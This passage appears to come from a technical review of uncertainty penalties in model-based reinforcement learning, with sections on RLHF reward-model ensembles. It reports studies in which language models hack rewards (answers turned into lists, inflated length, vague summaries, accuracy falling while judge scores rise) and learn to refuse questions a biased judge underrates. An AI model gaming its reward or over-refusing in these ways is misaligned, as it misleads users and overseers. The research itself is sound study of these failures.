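Queeney and colleagues chose c so that the average KL divergence between successive policies matched TRPO's, a control the POMBU paper lacks. UA-TRPO's gains therefore cannot come simply from smaller updates. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the new limit from that of restricting updates to well-covered directions, and either could account for most of the benefit.

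This kind of penalty is less useful for imagined data, because a larger batch requires only more computation and the learned model's errors remain however large the batch is.

### Returns that vary between runs

A policy can have a high average return and still fail badly in some runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, therefore maximise

J(π) − k · V(π)

where V is the variance of the return across runs of the same policy and k sets the degree of caution. Their algorithm, APO, learns from real experience without a model of the environment.

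Most single runs return more than the objective when k²V is greater than 1, where V is the variance of the return. For any distribution of returns, the chance that a run falls t or more below the average is at most V / (V + t²). The objective is kV below the average, and setting t = kV gives a chance of at most 1 / (1 + k²V). If the average return is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, V is 100. With k = 0.1, at least half of all runs then return 90 or more, and with k = 0.3, at least 90% return 70 or more.

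The penalty uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, so k depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies V by a hundred, so k has to be divided by ten to keep the same balance, while POMBU's α can stay the same.

APO and POMBU can penalize the same gait very differently. Suppose gait A returns 90 in every run, while gait B returns 110 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth, when the cheetah slips. B's average is 99 and its variance is 1,089. With k = 0.01, APO's objective is 90 for A and about 88 for B, so APO favors A. In a good ensemble trained on thousands of runs of both gaits, the networks would predict nearly the same average return for each gait, so σ would be close to zero and POMBU's penalty would do little to discourage a move to B. A third gait might give the same return in every run but be new to the ensemble, with the networks'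 predictions ranging from 70 to 150. POMBU's penalty would then be large, although V is zero.

More data therefore does not reduce V; only a change in behaviour can. This also makes the penalty a poor guide to exploration. Zhao and colleagues note that a large k discourages the policy from trying actions with variable results and can leave it stuck with a mediocre but predictable strategy.

APO cannot measure the variance of a policy it has not run, so Zhao and colleagues use the old policy's data to derive an upper bound on it. One part of the bound covers variation between runs from the same starting state, and the other covers variation between starting states. Combining this with Achiam and colleagues' bound on the average return gives a lower bound on J − kV that equals J − kV at the old policy. Maximising that lower bound exactly therefore cannot reduce J − kV, by the same argument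 that TRPO uses for J alone.

The practical algorithm does not keep this guarantee. It replaces the theoretical KL penalty with TRPO's KL limit, averages over states where the theory takes a maximum, and treats two constants as hyperparameters. With k = 0 it is TRPO. Neither its KL limit nor its variance penalty accounts for errors in the advantage estimates.

Zhao and colleagues compared APO with PPO, TRPO and A2C, an older policy-gradient algorithm, on 62 Atari games and 12 tasks with simulated robots. The table shows the number of games or tasks on which each algorithm had the highest reward late in training, excluding ties.

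| Measure | APO | PPO | TRPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, average reward | 29 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Atari, worst reward | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Robots, average reward | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Robots, worst reward | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

APO won most often on every measure. On Atari, its lead was smaller for the worst reward (7 games) than for the average reward (12 games), but it should be larger if the variance penalty mainly prevented bad runs. The results are therefore better evidence that APO trains well in general than that it controls bad runs. PAPO, a version that stops each update when the average KL divergence passes a threshold, did even better on the robots with the most joints.

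### Over-optimising a learned reward

Training a language model with human feedback creates a problem much closer to model exploitation. People compare pairs of answers, and a **reward model**, usually another language model that outputs a single number, learns to predict which answer they prefer. PPO then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Only the reward can be wrong, because the environment is known. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the state is just the text so far and each new token extends it in a known way.

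*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, following an earlier design by Gao and colleagues. The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from those labels. When PPO trained a language model on one small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

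The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. PPO maximizes the score minus w · log(new probability of the answer / initial probability), which on average subtracts w times the KL divergence from the initial language model. Unlike PPO's clipping, this penalty always measures change from the initial model, so small updates that add up to a large drift are still penalized. Like clipping, it does not distinguish well-supported gains from doubtful ones.

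Coste and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and compared three ways to combine their scores. The following example shows how each would score two answers, one ordinary and one that exploits an error in a single reward model.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
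| Exploits one model | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |

The second answer still has the higher mean, but the first scores higher under both cautious rules. The last column uses a reward penalty like MOPO's, but based on disagreement between reward models instead of the dynamics model's uncertainty.

One set of tests used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model, without any training, wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest combined score. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When a random quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree, the gain was up to about 70%. In that case, only the two cautious rules avoided over-optimisation.

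With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with w = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong to stop over-optimisation, and at that strength it considerably limited the gold score.

### Human preferences instead of a gold model

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members share a pretrained model with ensembles whose members do not.

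On a summarisation task with best-of-n, summaries chosen using an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models beat the initial model's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Both ensembles used the plain mean of their members' rewards. Subtracting the standard deviation as an uncertainty penalty made little difference, and the mean usually performed best or close to it, so most of the benefit in these tests came from averaging varied models.

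A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking after PPO training when they used a separate language model as the judge.

### How strong the penalty should be

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but pays a price, w times the KL divergence, for every departure from the ensemble's scores. The worst reward the adversary can achieve is

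−w · log(average of e^(−score/w))

The formula gives the mean score when w is very large, because the adversary can then change nothing, and the lowest score as w approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus 1/(2w) times the variance. This would fix the weight of the uncertainty penalty at 1/(2w), leaving nothing to tune.

For the exploiting answer in the table and w = 1, the exact formula gives 2.2, which is below the ordinary answer's 3 and above the lowest score. The variance rule gives −0.5, which is lower than any of the five models' predictions. The results differ because one outlier makes the scores far from normally distributed.

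Practice does not yet follow the formula. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, a variance weight of 0.5 worked best. Their PPO runs used w = 0.01, for which the formula gives a weight of 50. Hahami and colleagues use the same w for the adversary and the KL penalty only for simplicity. They allow the two to differ, which brings back a setting to tune. They report no experiments, but calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%, so even a theoretically correct weight would be applied to a very rough estimate.

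Much recent work tries to improve that uncertainty estimate or reduce the compute it needs, because running several reward models the size of a modern language model during training takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares ensembles with methods that estimate a distribution over the weights of a single model. It found that accuracy and calibration depended most on the reward model's size and the network it started from, and that many earlier studies would have done better by starting from a network already tuned for scoring answers. It does not test whether better uncertainty estimates reduce over-optimisation.

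*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a single reward model that also estimates how reliable each score is. During GRPO training, answers with uncertain scores get less weight in the advantage, so the method changes the update, as POMBU does, instead of lowering the reward. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty either with ensembles or by prompting a language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the penalty without any policy training, by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from each score before best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer.

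### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found several reward hacks that survived in their most varied ensembles. In their dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training with the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and lost their numbers, since a vague summary contains little that can be false.

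In these cases the ensemble's members agreed, so a penalty on their disagreement had no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the preference data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Networks that predict a robot's dynamics can share errors too.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part c that all models share and a part u of its own, with all the parts independent. For an ensemble of J models,

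variance of the mean score's error = variance of c + (variance of u) / J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J · variance of u

If c and u both have variance 1, five models give an error variance of 1.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. With fifty models, the error variance falls only to 1.02, while the disagreement rises to 0.98. The disagreement doesn't depend on c, because all the models share that error.

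Searching for high scores then finds the answers that c overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that the highest score among K answers overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the mean score, if the errors are roughly normally distributed and no error affects all answers to a prompt equally. For the best of 1,000 answers, this limit is about 4.1 with the five models above and 3.7 with infinitely many.

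*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty, weighted by w, multiplies the initial probability of each answer by e^(score/w), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Overrating an answer by one point therefore multiplies its probability relative to equally good answers by 2.7 when w = 1, and by 148 when w = 0.2. Averaging n reward models shrinks the gap due to their independent errors as 1/√n, but it doesn't reduce their shared error, so training converges to the best policy for the wrong reward. A stronger KL penalty reduces the damage, but it also limits the improvements that the reward models judge correctly.

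These formulas describe the exact optimum. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on summarisation and safety, PPO's reward stayed well below the optimum's at the same KL divergence, so the exponential growth overstates what a typical PPO run would do.

Even models from different companies can share exploitable errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from four developers, including the model being trained, judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the reward was their average confidence that a solution was right. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average confidence kept rising. The reward did not penalize disagreement among the models, so the experiment shows the limits of averaging but not how much a more cautious rule would have delayed the decline.

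Shared errors can also make rewards too low. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a language model acting as judge underrates a certain kind of correct answer, the model it trains learns to refuse such questions, and that the effect persists with a jury of several judges. An uncertainty penalty cannot correct this because it can only lower rewards.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are identical to those of accurate judges in a world where long answers really are one point better. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks whether a solution is correct. A single stronger judge is not enough, because when it disagrees with the others, either side could be wrong. Two outside measures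 with independent errors solve this problem, most convincingly when they work in different ways.

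## When disagreement between models is a poor guide

Every penalty on model uncertainty relies on the networks disagreeing where the model's errors can do harm. This can fail because the uncertainty estimate does not match the model's errors, or because the danger to the robot comes from something other than those errors. Even a correct estimate can make a policy so cautious that it never tries better actions. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

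### Estimates that do not match the errors

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Model-Based Actor-Critic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), a group that includes all three POMBU authors, tested how well common uncertainty estimates predict errors in Q. They ran a fixed policy in a simulator of a cart balancing a pole, subtracted the predicted Q values from the real returns, and plotted the errors against several uncertainty estimates. One estimate, which summed the one-step uncertainties along a 1,000-step imagined rollout, much as MOPO's reward penalties add up over a run, hardly tracked the errors. Estimates from two other algorithms also did worse than the group's own, which was the standard deviation across several value estimates.

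Wang and colleagues suggest that the sum grows large over 1,000 steps because model errors compound, and that MOPO's estimate may not suit learning with new data. Their evidence is a set of scatter plots from one small task, which do not include POMBU's own recursion.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *COMBO* on the jumping cheetah and angled ant tasks from the MOPO experiments. They fitted a line to predict the model's true error from MOPO's uncertainty estimate, and the fit was poor on both tasks.

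Both tests are stronger evidence against MOPO's uncertainty estimate, which is based on predicted noise, than against disagreement. But disagreement did no better than that estimate in MOPO's experiments on the same two tasks.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They trained 100 networks on Half Cheetah data and compared the networks' disagreement with the error that built up along imagined rollouts. The rank correlation was 0.80, so the networks mostly disagreed more where the error was larger. This ranking is good enough to decide where to stop trusting a model, but a penalty also needs estimates of the right size. If every σ were half as large as it should be, the ranking would be unchanged, but POMBU with α = 0.5 would behave as if α were 0.25, and its threshold on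 the probability of improvement would fall from 69% to 60%.

### Averaging the lower value estimates

Wang and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that ignores the most optimistic predictions. Their algorithm, CMBAC, builds on Janner and colleagues' MBPO:

1. Train seven networks and keep the five with the lowest error on held-out data.
2. Treat every possible group of M networks as one model. Pairs, for example, give ten models.
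3. Train a separate Q estimate for each model, using the next states which that model predicts.
4. For each action, drop the highest estimate and train the policy on the average of the rest.

Suppose all ten estimates give action X a value of 10. Nine of them give action Y a value of 9, and the tenth gives it 30 because of an error in one model. Y then has the higher average, 11.1 against 10. Removing the highest estimate lowers Y's average to 9, so X is chosen instead. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, which is 6.3 for Y, reverses the choice only if the multiple is above about 0.17.

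On a simulated humanoid, CMBAC needed 200,000 real steps to match what MBPO achieved with 300,000 and soft actor-critic with 3 million. Separate Q estimates helped on both tasks studied most closely, Ant and Walker2d. Dropping the highest estimate helped on Ant and Hopper, made little difference on Half Cheetah and hurt on Walker2d, where CMBAC's developers suspect that some optimism aids exploration.

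The CMBAC experiments also included a version that subtracts the standard deviation. After a search over four weights, it did about as well as CMBAC on Ant and Walker2d, but the same weight did much worse on Hopper and Humanoid. CMBAC also has a setting to tune, the group size M. With M = 1 for the two most complex robots and M = 3 for the rest, CMBAC still beat MBPO on several tasks. These results suggest that a standard-deviation penalty can work well but is harder to tune.

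CMBAC trains its policy with soft actor-critic, so it has no clipping and no limit on the KL divergence between updates. It also lowers the value of an uncertain action even when the policy isn't changing. A PPO version could compute its advantages from the lower estimates and keep clipping, which would make a separate update penalty unnecessary. Alternatively, the spread of the ten estimates could serve as σ in POMBU's penalty. As with QU-SAC's value networks, the spread would include errors that persist from step to step. The CMBAC paper tests neither combination.

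### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

COMBO avoids the estimation problem by penalising the absence of data directly. While it trains the Q function, it pushes down the values of actions that are common in the policy's imagined rollouts and pushes up the values of recorded actions. If Q is a table with one entry for each state and action, each round of training sets

Q(s, a) = target − η · (imagined share − recorded share) / training share

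The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The imagined share is how often the state and action occur in the policy's rollouts inside the model, and the recorded share is how often they occur in the data. COMBO trains on a mixture of both kinds of experience, and the training share is the frequency in that mixture. With equal parts of each, the formula gives:

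| Recorded share | Imagined share | Change to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | −2η |
| 1% | 3% | −η |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1% | 0% | +2η |

The formula doesn't include the networks' disagreement, so the penalty still works where all the networks make the same mistake, provided the mistake lies outside the data. However, a perfect model would receive the same penalty as a bad one. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough η makes the learned value, averaged over starting states, no higher than the true one. The required η shrinks with more data or a better model, but can be large.

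On the jumping task, COMBO's return was 5,309 and MOPO's was 4,017. When a robot arm had to learn to close a door from data that mostly showed it opening one, COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts and MOPO in 66%. COMBO's settings came from a rule that uses only the recorded data, so these results are more relevant to offline users than scores tuned in the real environment. On the standard benchmark of 12 data sets, COMBO averaged 66.8 and MOPO 36.7. That gap is weak evidence about the two kinds of penalty, because the later comparison by Ni and colleagues lists MOPO at 70.3 and COMBO still at 66.8.

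COMBO also uses an actor-critic method without PPO's limits on policy updates. Its penalty changes the ranking of policies, as a reward penalty does. A PPO version could compute its advantages from the conservative Q function, but it would still need clipping to limit the error in the surrogate objective. Adding POMBU's penalty would penalize many of the same unfamiliar actions twice.

### Uncertain predictions and dangerous actions

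An estimate can measure the model's uncertainty correctly and still be a bad guide to danger. In a workshop paper from July 2026, Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot has a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in 32 directions, but it doesn't observe how the obstacles move. A planner uses a learned model to try out 50 sequences of ten actions, and picks the one with the lowest cost:

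cost = predicted distance to the goal + a small charge for large actions + λ · risk

Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and changed only the risk term. One version used the model's uncertainty about its predicted states. The others used the shortest distance to an obstacle, the time until a collision, or a small network trained on past collisions. The table shows how often the robot collided in 200 runs.

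| λ | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Shortest distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

The number of runs with collisions rose from 52 to 68 with the uncertainty penalty. Each collision rate has a margin of error of about six points, so this is moderate evidence that the penalty does harm and much stronger evidence that it failed to help.

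The uncertainty was high in open areas where the model had little data, while collisions happen at the edges of obstacles. The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.06, because the model could predict their movement well once the lidar had detected them. Penalising uncertainty therefore pushed the robot towards predictable places, including narrow gaps beside obstacles.

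The planner's basic cost has no collision penalty, so the experiment used uncertainty as a substitute for one. MOPO and POMBU instead use uncertainty to guard against errors in a predicted reward, which would already include the cost of a collision. The shortest-distance signal also had an advantage because the planner computed it from the obstacles' current positions. Wang limits the claim to tasks with hidden variables and abrupt costs, and adds that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. Most of POMBU's tests are closer to the fully observable, smooth kind.

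POMBU's σ would in principle be a better guide here, because it measures only disagreement that affects rewards and values. It would hardly increase if the networks predicted different positions in open space, but it would increase if those positions were on either side of an obstacle's edge. If all the networks correctly predict a collision, σ is small, but the predicted return is already low.

Wang also compared four kinds of learned model whose ten-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two, and three of them led to statistically equivalent rewards. On a pendulum with hidden friction, two models' errors differed eightfold, but their rewards again did not differ significantly. A planner only has to rank its options, and a model that overrates every option by the same amount ranks them perfectly. POMBU's penalty still counts errors that all the options share.

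Wang recommends checking any risk signal against real outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3. For a penalty on policy updates, the equivalent check would compare σ with real errors in Q on the task itself. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only for a point moving in two or three dimensions.

Wang's planner has no policy to update, so neither PPO's limits nor an update penalty applies to it. If a policy were trained instead, measured distances or a collision predictor would belong in the reward, and clipping and the update penalty could stay as they are.

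### When caution costs more than it saves

Ni and colleagues illustrate excessive caution with a two-armed slot machine. All the recorded data come from arm 0, which pays one point half the time. The networks disagree roughly ten times as much on the untried arm 1 as on arm 0, so a strong enough reward penalty makes the agent always choose arm 0, whatever arm 1 pays.

Suppose an agent has 100 pulls and tries arm 1 ten times before choosing an arm for the rest. If arm 1 gives a point 10% of the time, the trial lowers the agent's total by about four points. If it gives a point 90% of the time, the agent earns about 90 points instead of 50. The uncertainty estimate is right in both cases, but the penalty prevents the agent from finding out which case it is in.

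The NEUBAY algorithm has no uncertainty penalty and maximises the average return over the ensemble. Each imagined rollout uses one randomly chosen network throughout. The policy has a memory of the run so far, so it can work out which network's predictions fit its experience and adapt during the run.

They also interpret the reward penalty as robust optimisation, in which the policy is optimised against an adversary. The adversary changes the probabilities of the next states to make the outcome worse, subject to a penalty of w times the KL divergence. Hahami and colleagues use the same kind of adversary for reward models. When w is large, the result is again roughly an average minus a variance divided by 2w, with both now taken over the next state's value.

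If the next state is worth 60 or 40 with equal probability, the average is 50. The robust value is 49 with w = 50 and about 43 with w = 5. A small w, like a large λ, therefore trains the agent for an environment whose transitions are biased against it. Most environments aren't biased this way, so the protection usually lowers the average return.

The derivation doesn't fully justify penalties on ensemble disagreement, because its variance comes from chance in the true environment, while Ni and colleagues note that an ensemble's variance mixes chance with lack of data. POMBU's penalty fits the adversarial reading even less well, since it applies to changes in the policy, whereas the adversary lowers the value of every action, including those the policy already takes.

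NEUBAY has no penalty, so it uses very long rollouts to guard against overrated values. The value target for an action adds the predicted rewards of H steps to γ^H times the Q estimate at the end of the rollout. At γ = 0.99, 95% of an error in that final estimate enters the target when H is 5, but only 13% when H is 200. NEUBAY continues each rollout until the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, which often takes hundreds of steps. Layer normalisation keeps the predicted states from growing without limit.

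The group then added a reward penalty to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. These are the average scores:

| λ | D4RL robots (12 data sets) | NeoRL robots (9) | Robot hand (3) | Ant in a maze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

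Strong penalties lowered the average score on every group of tasks, but a penalty greatly improved the score on some individual data sets. On one Hopper data set, it raised the score from 54 to 106. The data sets that gained most each needed a different λ, which matches the narrow useful range that Li and colleagues found on walking robots.

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 data sets, but it did not lead overall. On the D4RL robot tasks it scored 80.1, against 83.6 for the best cautious method, and on a full set of six maze tasks it scored 28.8 against 64.9. It did best on data from poor policies and worst on data that cover only a narrow range of behaviour. The researchers tuned two settings for each data set by testing in the real environment, as is common in this field.

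NEUBAY has no PPO-style limit on policy updates. Its memory network often has a much lower learning rate than the rest of the policy, which slows changes in behaviour and helps prevent value overestimation. An update penalty would not solve the slot machine problem either, because it would hold the policy near its starting point. POMBU's exploration policies could solve it, but only with access to the real environment.

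### Stopping rollouts instead of penalising them

The main reply to these objections is that disagreement is useful for deciding where to use the model at all. Infoprop, a method from Frauenknecht and colleagues, ends an imagined rollout if the uncertainty at a single step crosses a threshold, which suggests that the rollout has left the region the data cover. It also ends the rollout if the uncertainty accumulated since the start crosses a second threshold, because many small errors can add up even within that region.

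Infoprop also keeps the networks' ignorance from posing as randomness in the environment. Suppose each network predicts the next value of a joint angle with a variance of 0.04, and the networks' means differ with a variance of 0.01. Picking a network at random, as MBPO does, gives a total variance of 0.05. Infoprop proceeds in three steps:

1. It combines the networks into one prediction and draws a sample from a random network.
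2. It shrinks the sample's distance from the combined mean by the factor 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.
3. It adds noise with a variance of (1 − 0.8) · 0.04 = 0.008.

The result has a variance of 0.04, which is the environment's own randomness. The variance of the added noise measures how much the disagreement has blurred the prediction. It would be zero if the networks agreed exactly, and 0.02 if their means had a variance of 0.04. Infoprop uses the accumulated entropy of this noise, a measure of its spread, to determine when there is too much uncertainty.

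Some evidence comes from the Mini Wheelbot, the one-wheeled robot that learned to race from 11 minutes of real data. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) report that a person provided the first minute by steering the robot with a joystick while a model-predictive controller kept it upright. The learned policy completed its first lap after six minutes. After 11 minutes it averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the controller, and completed more than three times as many laps as the controller. It had learned to slide through fast corners, a behaviour that is hard to reproduce in a conventional simulator.

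This shows that a learned model with stopping rules can be accurate enough to train a policy for an unstable physical robot. But the result comes from a single training run, and the baseline was weak because nobody had designed a controller for this racing task before. There was also no run without stopping rules, or with a reward penalty instead, so it is unclear how much Infoprop itself contributed.

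Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe a solution to the problem in Wang's arena. Their group trained a filter that replaces a proposed action with the closest one that avoids both known failures and uncertain regions. The designers define failures separately from uncertainty, so uncertainty doesn't have to serve as a measure of danger. The group reports that this reduced failures a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures.

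Stopping rollouts early works with any policy optimiser, because it only changes the imagined data. PPO's clipping would still be necessary. An update penalty would matter less, since the most uncertain steps would be gone, but POMBU's recursion would need to change, because it assumes that no uncertainty remains after the last step of a rollout. If a rollout stops early, an action just before the cut would get a σ close to zero, even though the model is about to become unreliable. The recursion would have to start from an estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

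Stopping rollouts too early can also hurt performance. When Ni and colleagues lowered their threshold so that it also cut off the most uncertain tenth of the recorded data, NEUBAY's score on the D4RL robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The shorter rollouts relied more on the learned Q values, which became far too high. Offline learning collects no new real data that could correct them.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

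The reply also depends on the kind of model. Infoprop assumes that the networks have enough capacity and that their errors are unbiased within the trusted region. These assumptions are more plausible for models that predict joint angles and velocities than for models that compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of algorithms that learn from images. They trained it on four simulated tasks, with five runs each, and measured how much five networks disagreed when predicting the next internal state.

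When predictions for Half Cheetah started from an unfamiliar state, those of an ordinary ensemble became unstable, and its disagreement stayed high as its errors grew. The Dreamer-type model drifted back to internal states that were common in its training data. Its disagreement shrank there, even though the predicted movement no longer matched the real one. For example, such a model might predict that a stumbling robot recovers its stride when the real robot falls. If the familiar states also bring high rewards, the predicted return is too high.

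Berger and colleagues call their pictures of this drift observations rather than definitive findings. If the effect is common, neither of Infoprop's stopping rules would end the rollout once it had returned to familiar states. POMBU's σ would include the first uncertain steps but add almost nothing for the wrong steps that follow. PPO's limits would slow the policy's move towards the overrated behaviour but not prevent it.
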